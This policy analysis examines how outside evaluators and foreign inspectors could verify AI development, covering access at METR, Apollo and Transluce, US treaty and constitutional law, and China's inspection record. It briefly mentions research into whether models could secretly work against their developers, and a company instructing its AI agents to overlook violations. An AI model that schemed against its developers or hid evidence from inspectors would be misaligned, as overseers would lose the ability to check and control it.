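METR's first large report from inside Anthropic came out on November 5. METR had spent eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025.

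METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. As a result, readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

The access was still useful. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but only someone with access to both versions could tell that it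 left a different impression from the private one.

OpenAI's program is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on November 16 that it would admit METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Depending on the project, they can see saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each group has an agreed subject. Apollo, for instance, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers.

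NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes limits on outside assessors' access to OpenAI. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that these limits matter because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

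Apollo also cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation from Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. An inspection agreement would also need to state clearly what staff may tell inspectors and protect those who talk.

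Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the group's access to the company. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

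OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised, and Transluce's description supports his argument.

### Inspecting a whole company

Choussat and Khoja, of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, want inspectors to have far more access than any evaluator has now. Under their plan for whole-lab inspection, published in August, American and Chinese inspectors would read a company's records, sit alongside its researchers and data-center staff, question them and examine the hardware.

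Choussat and Khoja think inspections would be simple to set up, because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most chips and check whether they were forbidden research. AI systems would search the rest of the records for anything suspicious. To find projects hidden elsewhere, inspectors would compare chip makers' sales records with the chips each company had declared.

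This would let governments enforce rules they couldn't check with power meters, such as limits on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or which skills a company may train into its models. It would also need no new technology. Choussat and Khoja expect it to keep working for many years while engineers develop better equipment.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Whole-lab inspection |
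|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent | Six weeks | As long as the slowdown lasts |
| What outsiders can read | About as much as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, tests and records | Messages, code, work logs and chip records |
| Who receives the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions, and a board committee in full | The inspectors' governments |

The last row creates a privacy problem for customers. METR can protect customers by not disclosing their data, but an inspector who reports to Beijing could do harm just by reading it. The company would have to remove names and conversations before inspectors logged in, and it could remove evidence at the same time. Choussat and Khoja do not discuss customers.

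Scale is a more manageable problem. At METR's rate of about 15 interviews in eleven weeks, one team would need some 70 years to interview 5,000 technical staff. A hundred teams, or 250 people, would need about eight and a half months. Inspectors would not have to interview everyone, and software could do much of the reading. But Choussat and Khoja suggest this software might include the company's own AI agents, which a cheating company could instruct to overlook things. Inspectors would be safer using their own system, but then the company would have to let a rival's AI read its files.

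Recruiting inspectors may be harder than paying for them. Most people who can recognize a disguised training run work for AI companies, used to work for them, or know people who do. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client could not legally audit it. Chinese inspectors in California would have fewer ties to company employees, but the skill they need to spot a violation would also let them use what they read.

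OpenAI's program includes "cool off periods", and a treaty could similarly bar inspectors from working for a competitor until the methods they had seen were out of date. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels of secrecy and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names for the models. METR's precautions guard well against gossip and carelessness, but they would do much less against inspectors whose own government wanted the secret.

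Inspections could also expose the leading company's secrets. Choussat and Khoja argue that these leak anyway, but Anthropic's redactions suggest that it disagrees. Anthropic would have had little reason to remove so much from METR's report if it thought competitors already knew it. Redacting takes little effort, so the company may have removed some things its rivals had already worked out. Foreign spies may also know more than American competitors do. But Anthropic's decision about whether to accept inspectors would depend more on what it believes about its secrets than on whether it is right.

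### Are AI companies like chemical companies?

American chemical companies accepted inspectors partly because the public associated them with poison gas and napalm. AI companies have a similar motive. Altman made his promise after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Anthropic announced its outside evaluators in the same week that one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

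A good reputation also helps companies hire. Amodei asks recruits who joined his company because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Letting in foreign inspectors would bring less of this benefit. Some employees might admire a company that did so, but politicians could accuse it of handing American technology to China.

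AI companies are also helping to write the rules, as chemical companies did. Anthropic has proposed that large developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would match evaluators with companies to keep companies from seeking out lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. IFP wants a government institute and the industry to lead a consortium that would test verification equipment and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. That work could give companies confidence in the equipment before anyone required it. Companies would have less influence over a treaty, because Beijing would also have to agree to the rules.

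The comparison is least encouraging on secrets. A company that develops frontier models is more like a drug company than a bulk chemical maker, because much of its advantage would fit on a small drive or in a researcher's memory. Even a chip count could be sensitive, since Anthropic gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information it does not publish. Cloud companies are closer to bulk chemical makers, because their advantage lies in buildings, power supplies and many chips, which nobody can copy by looking at them. They might accept a count of their racks fairly easily and object only when inspectors asked what the chips were doing. Google owns large data centers and builds frontier models, so it would have both sets of concerns.

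### What a halted company would give up to train again

Chemical companies risked losing some of their foreign trade if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A halted AI company would have more at stake, because it could not train another frontier model without admitting inspectors. It might therefore accept access it would refuse today.

But a halt would also benefit a company in some ways. It could keep selling its existing models, save the cost of training new ones and stop worrying that a competitor would overtake it. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion if it resumed training with its secrets intact and $40 billion if it stayed halted. It should accept inspectors unless it expects leaks to cost it more than $60 billion. If the savings from not training made the halted company worth $80 billion, an expected loss of more than $20 billion would justify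 refusing.

The leading company has the most reason to refuse, since a halt in training preserves its lead and inspectors could learn the most from it. A company in third place has fewer secrets worth stealing and can only catch up by training. Weaker companies might therefore ask for inspections while the strongest one resists.

Investors would probably split in a similar way. Those who paid a high price because they expected better models would want training to resume, and might readily accept inspectors to make that happen. But if most of a company's value came from methods its competitors lacked, its investors could lose more from a leak than from a long halt.

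Cloud customers would gain little from inspections unless they wanted to train frontier models themselves. A bank or hospital that rents chips might move its work rather than let foreign officials see records of it, and a cloud company that feared losing such customers would resist inspections. The threat of customers leaving is strongest if inspections cover only a few sites. Under the MIRI draft, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would be open to inspection, so a customer who wanted to avoid inspectors could use only a very small cluster.

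## Does American law allow foreign inspectors into private data centers?

An American company can invite foreign inspectors into its data center if it follows export rules. But no American law lets the government force a company to admit foreign inspectors to check its AI training. Congress could pass one, as it did for chemical weapons inspectors in 1998. The Constitution would limit how the inspections worked. In the 1998 law, Congress also added exceptions that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not allow.

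### Treaty or ordinary law

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for Congress, cites estimates that more than 90 percent of American agreements with other countries are executive agreements, which the president makes without that approval. In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress approve the deal by passing an ordinary law. In a sole executive agreement, the president relies only on the powers of the office.

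Congress has approved limits on weapons by ordinary law before. In 1972, at President Nixon's request, both houses passed a joint resolution approving an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress can even authorize the president to substantially change an existing arms control treaty this way.

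Legal scholars disagree about how far this power goes, and no court has held that executive agreements can always replace treaties. Mulligan cites John Yoo's view that arms control requires a treaty but agreements on international commerce do not. An AI agreement could be both, because it could regulate commerce by limiting companies' training runs and also limit the Pentagon's clusters, which looks more like arms control.

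The president probably could not make a binding deal of this kind alone. The U.S. Code's *Policy formulation* section requires either a treaty or a new law for any militarily significant limit on American forces or armaments. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it intended to consider such limits only as treaties. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* explains that the Senate had attached this declaration to other major treaties to discourage presidents from seeking simple majorities in both houses instead.

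Using an ordinary law instead of a treaty would save only about seven votes in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there to overcome a filibuster, while a treaty needs 67, and bills also have to pass the House.

A treaty would usually need an ordinary law as well. Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning American courts can enforce them as soon as the treaty takes effect. Others bind the United States toward its partners, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot spend federal money by itself, and some have said that it cannot create crimes by itself either. An inspection system would probably need federal money to pay its staff and criminal penalties for owners who kept inspectors out.

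The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. Amy Smithson wrote during this gap, in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology), that the United States was not fully complying with the treaty. Chemical companies that had accepted the treaty's reporting duties still had no guidelines for meeting them. A similar gap after an AI treaty could keep American companies from resuming frontier training for another 18 months, because Beijing would have little reason to let them resume before inspectors could legally enter their data centers. Congress could avoid this by approving the agreement and the inspection powers in the same law.

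A president could start by agreeing with Beijing, without the Senate, on a halt that was not legally binding. The Justice Department's opinion lists the unwritten American and Soviet understanding that paused nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 among the arrangements that presidents made without the Senate. Companies that wanted to resume training could then volunteer to admit inspectors. This might work for a few large companies, but inspectors would have no right to enter an undeclared data center or one belonging to a company that refused.

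### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. If the American government forced a company to admit foreign inspectors, the government would be responsible for their search.

The basic rule for inspecting businesses comes from *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), in which an Idaho plumbing and electrical company turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the company but made the warrant, known as an administrative warrant, fairly easy to get. The government can show that it chose the site under reasonable standards, such as a plan that treats similar businesses alike, instead of showing that the business has probably broken the law. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011), the Court expected most businesses to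 consent to inspection without a warrant.

Administrative warrants, which don't require an accusation of wrongdoing, would suit routine inspections of declared data centers. Congress could require owners to register every cluster above a certain size, and direct inspectors to visit each one on a schedule or choose among them at random. A judge would check that the site was on the register, that the inspectors had followed the selection rules, and that they planned to look only at what the agreement covered.

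The government can inspect without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, whose owners should expect inspections. The test comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987), in which police had searched a junkyard for stolen car parts. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Invalidates Los Angeles Law Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* (2015) lists three requirements: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary for the rules to work, and the law must protect owners about as well as a warrant would, for example by limiting when inspectors come and what they examine.

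The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it struck down, by five votes to four, a Los Angeles rule requiring hotels to show police their guest records on demand. The Court noted that it had only ever recognized four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It reasoned that hotels pose no comparable risk to the public and that most of the rules they follow apply to many other businesses. Little concludes in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that most inspection programs must now let owners contest a demand before punishing them for refusing it.

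Data centers would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. Like hotels, they mostly follow rules on buildings, power and privacy that cover many other businesses. The government would have a stronger case if Congress had halted frontier training for fear of a catastrophe, because it could then argue that these sites pose a serious risk to the public. Their short history of regulation would not disqualify them. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the Supreme Court held that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation matter more than its age.

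Lower courts still apply the exception to other industries. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a massage business despite the hotel decision. A few years of licenses, chip registers and regular visits might therefore bring frontier data centers within the exception. An ordinary company with a room full of servers would have a much better argument against the exception, and the MIRI draft could cover such companies because it applies to clusters as small as 17 H100s.

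Congress would gain little by relying on this exception at declared sites, since administrative warrants are easy to get. It would matter more for surprise visits to undeclared sites, where a warrant usually requires evidence about the particular building unless the government can show that it chose the building by a neutral rule. Congress might write such a rule for AI by making every building that draws more than a certain amount of power eligible for a random visit. Inspectors could then find some secret clusters without accusing anyone, but they would also visit many aluminum smelters and steel mills.

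A cloud customer, such as a bank that stores files on rented computers, may have its own claim to privacy in those files, so the cloud company's consent might not be enough to let inspectors read them. Inspectors could avoid most of this problem by counting chips or measuring power, but not by re-running a customer's job.

### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A trade secret can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use and disclose data the company had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could claim payment for secrets it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed their protection. Monsanto could not claim payment for data it submitted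 after 1978, because by then companies could see from the law how the agency might use what they sent.

AI companies would probably be in a similar position. If Congress announced that inspectors would read the code of every large training run, a company that then chose to train would have a weak claim over what the inspectors were allowed to see. It would have a stronger claim over methods it had developed before the halt and expected to keep secret.

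This reasoning depends on treating permission to train as a benefit that the government may attach conditions to. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend the Monsanto decision to raisin farmers, saying that permission to sell produce was not a special benefit the government could grant in exchange for part of the crop. A court would have to decide whether training a frontier model is more like selling a dangerous pesticide or selling raisins. The government would have the better argument if it had halted training because of serious danger.

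Forcing owners to admit visitors can also count as a taking, even if the visitors learn nothing. California once let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court ruled that the state had taken the farmers' right to exclude people and owed them payment. But the Court made an exception for access that the government requires as a condition of a license or permit, if the condition relates closely to the risk and is roughly proportional to it. It expected most health and safety inspections to qualify.

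An inspection that comes with permission to train should fit this exception fairly well, because the inspectors would be checking the training that creates the risk. The exception fits less well when a company only wants to keep serving its users. Permanent equipment may also be harder to justify than visits. In 1982 the Court held that even a small cable television installation on a landlord's roof was a taking, so a room full of inspectors' computers might be one too. The rent for such a room would be small next to the cost of a data center, and the larger claims would be over lost secrets.

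### Showing code to a foreigner can be an export

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese citizen who is not a permanent resident of the United States, the Commerce Department treats this as an export to China, which lawyers call a deemed export, even though nothing leaves the country. Letting a foreigner inspect equipment or talking with one can also count if it reveals controlled technology.

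Inspectors who only counted racks or read a power meter would probably need no license, because they would learn little about how the technology works. Interviews and code reviews would be more likely to require one. The rules do not cover published information, so an inspector could freely discuss a published paper, but discussing unpublished details of a chip design or a training system might require a license.

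In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. An inspection agreement that relied on the current list of controlled technology could therefore stop working if the list changed.

The executive branch could solve much of this itself by issuing licenses or writing an exception for inspectors. Export rules already have an exception for the OPCW's official inspection work. The political difficulty would be greater than the legal one. A license to show frontier training code to Chinese officials would seem to contradict the purpose of American chip controls, and Congress could forbid it.

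### The Senate's conditions on the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best guide to what Congress might demand. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, so it would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. To win those votes, the treaty's supporters agreed to 28 conditions, which were almost as long as the treaty itself. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described the resolution containing these conditions as one of "unusual breadth and scope" and promised to carry it out. Senators had dropped five other conditions that would have stopped the president from ratifying the treaty.

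Several conditions in the resolution of the U.S. Senate (1997) would matter for data centers:

- Nothing in the treaty requires the United States to weaken its export controls.
- Nothing in it requires any action that the Constitution forbids, "as interpreted by the United States."
- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
- If an OPCW employee leaks an American company's secrets and causes a loss, the United States withholds half its yearly contribution until the OPCW waives that person's immunity or the company is satisfied.
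- If an owner refuses entry, the government must get an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection.

The last condition was a response to critics such as the legal scholar Ronald Rotunda, who saw important Fourth Amendment objections to the treaty. It probably went further than the Constitution required. Under *Barlow's*, the government can get an administrative warrant by showing specific evidence of a violation, even if that evidence doesn't meet the criminal standard. But courts might have required a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection meant to gather evidence for a prosecution.

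One of the Senate's conditions also requires the United States to urgently request a challenge inspection if the president finds persuasive evidence that another country has violated the treaty in a way that threatens American security. The United States has never requested one.

### The 1998 Implementation Act

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, turned the Senate's demands into detailed procedures. The government must first ask the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason." If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials give a judge a sworn statement that the plant must report its chemicals, that the OPCW chose it properly, and that the visit stays within the treaty's limits on the number and length of inspections. If the statement is complete, the judge must promptly issue a warrant.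 Willfully blocking an authorized inspection is illegal.

For a challenge inspection, the judge needs evidence that someone has probably violated the act. The government must give the judge the accusing state's evidence or reasons, along with any other relevant information the government has. An accusing state that wanted to protect its spies might supply too little evidence to persuade the judge. The United States would then have to keep inspectors out of a private building that the treaty obliged it to open.

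The same procedure would be harder to use under the MIRI draft, which gives the inspected state 24 hours to open a suspected site. An American judge can issue a warrant in a few hours if the evidence is ready. But if China had learned of a secret cluster in Texas from an informant, it would have to tell American officials enough of the informant's story to convince a judge, and those officials might work out who the informant was.

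Congress added several other protections that would have larger effects on AI inspections than on chemical ones:

| Rule in the 1998 act | Effect of the same rule on AI inspections |
|---|---|
| Samples stay in the United States | If the rule covered data, code and saved models could not go to a checking facility on neutral ground |
| Research data is off limits unless the treaty requires access | The agreement would have to list the training records that inspectors need |
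| An FBI agent accompanies nearly every inspection team | Spying would be harder, but employees might speak less freely |
| The president may reject an inspector who threatens the country's "economic well-being" | Almost any skilled Chinese AI researcher could fit this description |
| The president may refuse any inspection that may threaten national security | Washington could close the sites that worried Beijing most |

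The U.S. Code also bars courts from reviewing the president's objections to an inspector. This rule takes little away from other countries because the treaty already lets every member reject inspectors.

In 1997 the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro warned chemical companies that suing over a stolen secret would be expensive and probably would not cover the damage. The 1998 act lets a company sue the United States for its losses if an inspector takes its secrets, and the government cannot claim immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which officials seek redress by other means, such as diplomacy. It must then present enough evidence to show that an inspector took or disclosed its information without permission. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim.

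AI companies might find this first step difficult. Suppose a Chinese developer adopts an American company's training method six months after an inspection. The inspector may have leaked it, but the developer may also have hired someone who knew it or worked it out independently. Under the U.S. Code, judges must consider whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection, and in AI it often would. Judges would also have to decide how much the method was worth. The claims could run to billions of dollars, and Congress would have to be willing to pay them.

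The act is meant to recover that money from whoever caused the leak. An inspector responsible for the leak faces at least ten years of sanctions, and a government that knowingly encouraged it faces at least five. The inspector's spouse and minor children can also lose the right to enter the United States. But many of the penalties on governments end arms sales, aid and credit. The United States already sells China no weapons and gives it little aid, so these penalties would do little to deter Beijing.

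Under the act, nobody can also be required to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the treaty, as a condition of receiving a benefit from the United States. This rule would conflict directly with exchanging inspections for resumed training if Congress copied it into an AI law, because the government could not require a company to give up its right to demand a warrant in return for permission to train. The exchange would still be possible, since companies could consent freely and the government could get warrants, but each refusal would take longer to resolve.

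### How much did the exceptions weaken reciprocity?

Smithson warned Congress that other countries would copy its exceptions. A president who could refuse a challenge inspection in the United States would have trouble objecting when another government refused one. She thought the rule on samples could also backfire, because settling whether a country had cheated might require a certified foreign laboratory.

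The warrant rules for routine inspections do little harm to other countries, because judges must approve any request that meets the treaty's terms. Keeping samples in the United States does more harm, although Smithson expected inspectors to use outside laboratories rarely, since they bring their own equipment. The president's right to refuse inspections is the most serious exception, because a president can use it to keep inspectors out of any site, and Congress set no limit on how often.

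Nobody knows how much this matters in practice. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to decide whether to refuse one, and routine inspections have continued in the United States and elsewhere. The exceptions may be one reason nobody has requested a challenge inspection, but probably not the main one.

Such exceptions would matter much sooner under an AI agreement, because a president could refuse an inspection in the first month. China could respond immediately by refusing an equivalent inspection or withholding its approval for the next American training run, so a president would face worse consequences for refusing than under the chemical treaty. But Beijing would know that the power to refuse existed and would probably demand the same power for itself.

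### A national security exclusion in the treaty itself

The United States was more open with the International Atomic Energy Agency. It signed an Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009, giving the agency more information about American nuclear activities and more access to them. The agreement excludes access to activities of direct national security significance and to the places and information associated with them. The United States may also use managed access to protect such activities.

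The US government decides what the exclusion covers, so in practice it may protect as much as the president's power to refuse inspections under the 1998 chemical treaty law. But the agency accepted the exclusion in advance, so a refusal is lawful under the Additional Protocol, whereas using the president's power would breach the chemical treaty.

An exclusion like this is tolerable in the nuclear case because the United States is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors can confirm that it is keeping its promises without seeing its weapons plants. The United States accepted the protocol largely to encourage countries without nuclear weapons to accept stricter inspections, and those countries did not get the same exclusion.

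But if an AI agreement also limited military training, a forbidden run could take place inside an excluded site. The danger depends on how many chips the site holds and how low the limit is. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 12 days, while a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years. Rivals might accept small excluded sites under a high limit if they could confirm the number of chips from outside or at the door. They could not safely accept a large excluded site under either limit.

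### State laws and federal bills

States have moved faster than Congress to regulate frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. It does not give those evaluators a right of entry.

State laws that require outside audits go further, and they could help an inspection agreement. Companies would get used to keeping records that an outsider can check, as chemical companies did before the OPCW arrived. Regular audits would also add to the pattern of close regulation that courts look for before allowing warrantless inspections. But an auditor who works for the company under state law is very different from an inspector who reports to a foreign government. The Constitution bars states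 from making treaties, so California could not offer Beijing access to its data centers even if the companies agreed.

The proposals in Congress would give access to American officials rather than foreign inspectors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from the developers of advanced models. A law like this would make an international agreement easier to carry out, because American officials could collect the evidence and show foreign inspectors only what the agreement required. But the inspectors would have to trust that the officials had left nothing out, so they would still want to check some of the evidence at the site.

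### What a statute could and could not change

Congress could remove most of the obstacles with one law. It could approve the agreement, require owners to register their clusters, authorize administrative warrants to inspect declared sites, and punish anyone who blocked an inspection. It could also exempt inspectors from export licenses for whatever the agreement let them see, override conflicting state laws, and compensate companies for leaked secrets. The 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention bans sending samples abroad and gives the president a general right to turn inspectors away from private companies, but Congress could leave out both exceptions because the Constitution does not require them.

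Neither a statute nor a treaty could remove the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. Congress could speed up the process and set clear standards, but some private owners would still have the right to have a judge review an inspection demand, and the judge could reject it for lack of evidence. The agreement would have to allow for this review, perhaps by giving the United States a few days to get a warrant while inspectors watched the exits and the power supply.

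Congress would also have to pay for any property taken through inspections, though it could reduce the amount by telling companies the rules before they resumed training. It could not fully control how a president handled military secrets, because courts have recognized broad presidential authority over them. Even under a well-written law, foreign inspectors would therefore have less certain access to classified clusters than to commercial ones.

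Finally, Congress could not stop a later Congress from repealing foreign inspectors' access. According to the Justice Department's opinion, a new statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts, even though the United States remains bound by its promises to its treaty partners. China might open its data centers in return for access to American ones, then lose that access after the next election.

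## Would China open its data centers?

China has admitted foreign inspectors for decades, mostly to civilian sites and under rules it helped negotiate. It has usually refused inspections when it felt accused or when they concerned its nuclear weapons. It could treat AI data centers either way, because it sees AI as both an ordinary industry and a source of military power.

### Inspectors China already admits

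China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and declared a small, already dismantled weapons program. By 2016 the OPCW had carried out more than 400 inspections there. Some of these concern chemical weapons that Japanese forces abandoned in China during the Second World War. Beijing has good reason to welcome those visits, since Japan has to pay for the cleanup, so the visits to ordinary chemical plants are better evidence of what China will tolerate.

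The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets China keep nuclear weapons, so China does not have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Since 1989 it has offered the agency a list of civilian facilities, and inspectors choose a few of them. In 2002 it became the first of the five recognized nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, though its version mainly requires reports about nuclear cooperation with countries that have no such weapons. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how treaties might fail, notes that the agency's inspectors work alongside two Chinese government bodies. It describes this arrangement as a possible model for AI, even though Chinese regulators often lack the independence to enforce the law consistently. The model is limited because China chose the sites on the list and left its weapons plants off it.

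China has been more guarded about nuclear tests. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. It agreed to host 11 monitoring stations, but the treaty's organization certified the first only in 2016. During the negotiations, China tried to make on-site inspections harder to start. The draft required 26 votes from the 51-member Executive Council, China wanted 34, and the negotiators settled on 30. Abstaining therefore makes a test-ban inspection less likely, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it makes an inspection more likely. China also objected to inspections based on other countries' intelligence, which it thought a few powerful states could abuse.

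If China took the same position on AI, it would accept scheduled visits to declared data centers much more readily than surprise visits to suspected ones. The MIRI draft would suit China fairly well, because it could block any challenge inspection of its territory.

### When China has refused

Beijing has long said that the United States and Russia should cut their nuclear arsenals before asking China to join talks. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each, so the United States would have to give up almost nine-tenths of its warheads. Chinese strategists also argue that a smaller force depends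 more on secrecy, since an enemy that knew where the weapons were might destroy them all at once.

China suspended nuclear consultations with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, but its position has softened a little since then. In November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American leaders met in Shenzhen and committed to maintaining strategic stability, according to *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China's Shenzhen* (Zhao and Sun, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times. The three countries now plan to discuss reducing nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), but neither the commitment nor the planned talks give anyone a right to inspect.

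The argument about arsenals would only partly apply to AI. China also has fewer AI chips than the United States, and could argue that the country that is ahead should accept limits first. But a halt would already bind both countries, and refusing inspectors would keep China from resuming the training it needs to catch up.

China also refused laboratory audits after the outbreak of Covid-19. A team led by the World Health Organization visited Wuhan in early 2021, and its members complained that they had not received enough raw data. When the organization proposed audits of the city's laboratories that July, a Chinese vice health minister, Zeng Yixin, rejected the plan as arrogant toward science. No treaty obliged China to agree, and accepting the audits would have looked like an admission that a laboratory might have caused the pandemic. Accepting a challenge inspection of a data center would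 similarly look like an admission that China might have broken the agreement.

### A precedent from the stock market

The closest precedent for China accepting inspections in exchange for something it wants comes from accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges. For more than a decade, China denied it access to audit records in the mainland and Hong Kong, citing secrecy and sovereignty. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that would eventually force Chinese companies off American exchanges if the board still could not inspect their auditors.

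Beijing signed an access agreement in August 2022. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they chose which audits to examine, read the papers without redactions and interviewed the auditors. That December the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time. China later dropped a rule that Chinese regulators had to lead such inspections.

China has let American officials read records it once treated as too sensitive to show them, when its companies would otherwise have lost their New York listings. Permission to train frontier models could be worth much more. The precedent also shows how a state might limit what inspectors see. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They may have had other reasons, but leaving also meant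 the board could not inspect their later audits. In an AI agreement, China might open the data centers of Alibaba and Tencent and move sensitive work to sites it had not offered. Inspectors would need to know how many chips those sites held.

Audit papers are also much less dangerous to share than training code, because a leaked audit might embarrass a company but would not help a rival build anything.

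### Laws that would catch inspectors

Several Chinese laws would make an inspector's ordinary work risky:

- The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defense. It also protects "work secrets", which fall short of state secrets but could do harm if they leaked.
- The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, extends espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security and interests.
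- The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. Important data also needs a security review before it leaves the country.
- The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, restricts sending customers' data abroad.

An inspector who photographed a rack, asked an engineer how a cluster worked or copied a month of logs could break one or more of these laws, and so could an engineer who answered. Interviews would probably produce little information unless Beijing gave employees written protection and they trusted it.

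The laws are a much bigger obstacle for a company acting alone than for the government. A Chinese company that invited foreign inspectors without official approval would be taking a serious risk. The leadership could exempt inspectors from these laws without facing the court challenges and Senate votes that would slow Washington. The change to the audit rule suggests it would do so for a good enough deal.

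China's National Intelligence Law creates the opposite problem because it requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American officials would assume that any Chinese inspector in California might have to report to an intelligence agency. Recent news would strengthen that suspicion. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November 2026 over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

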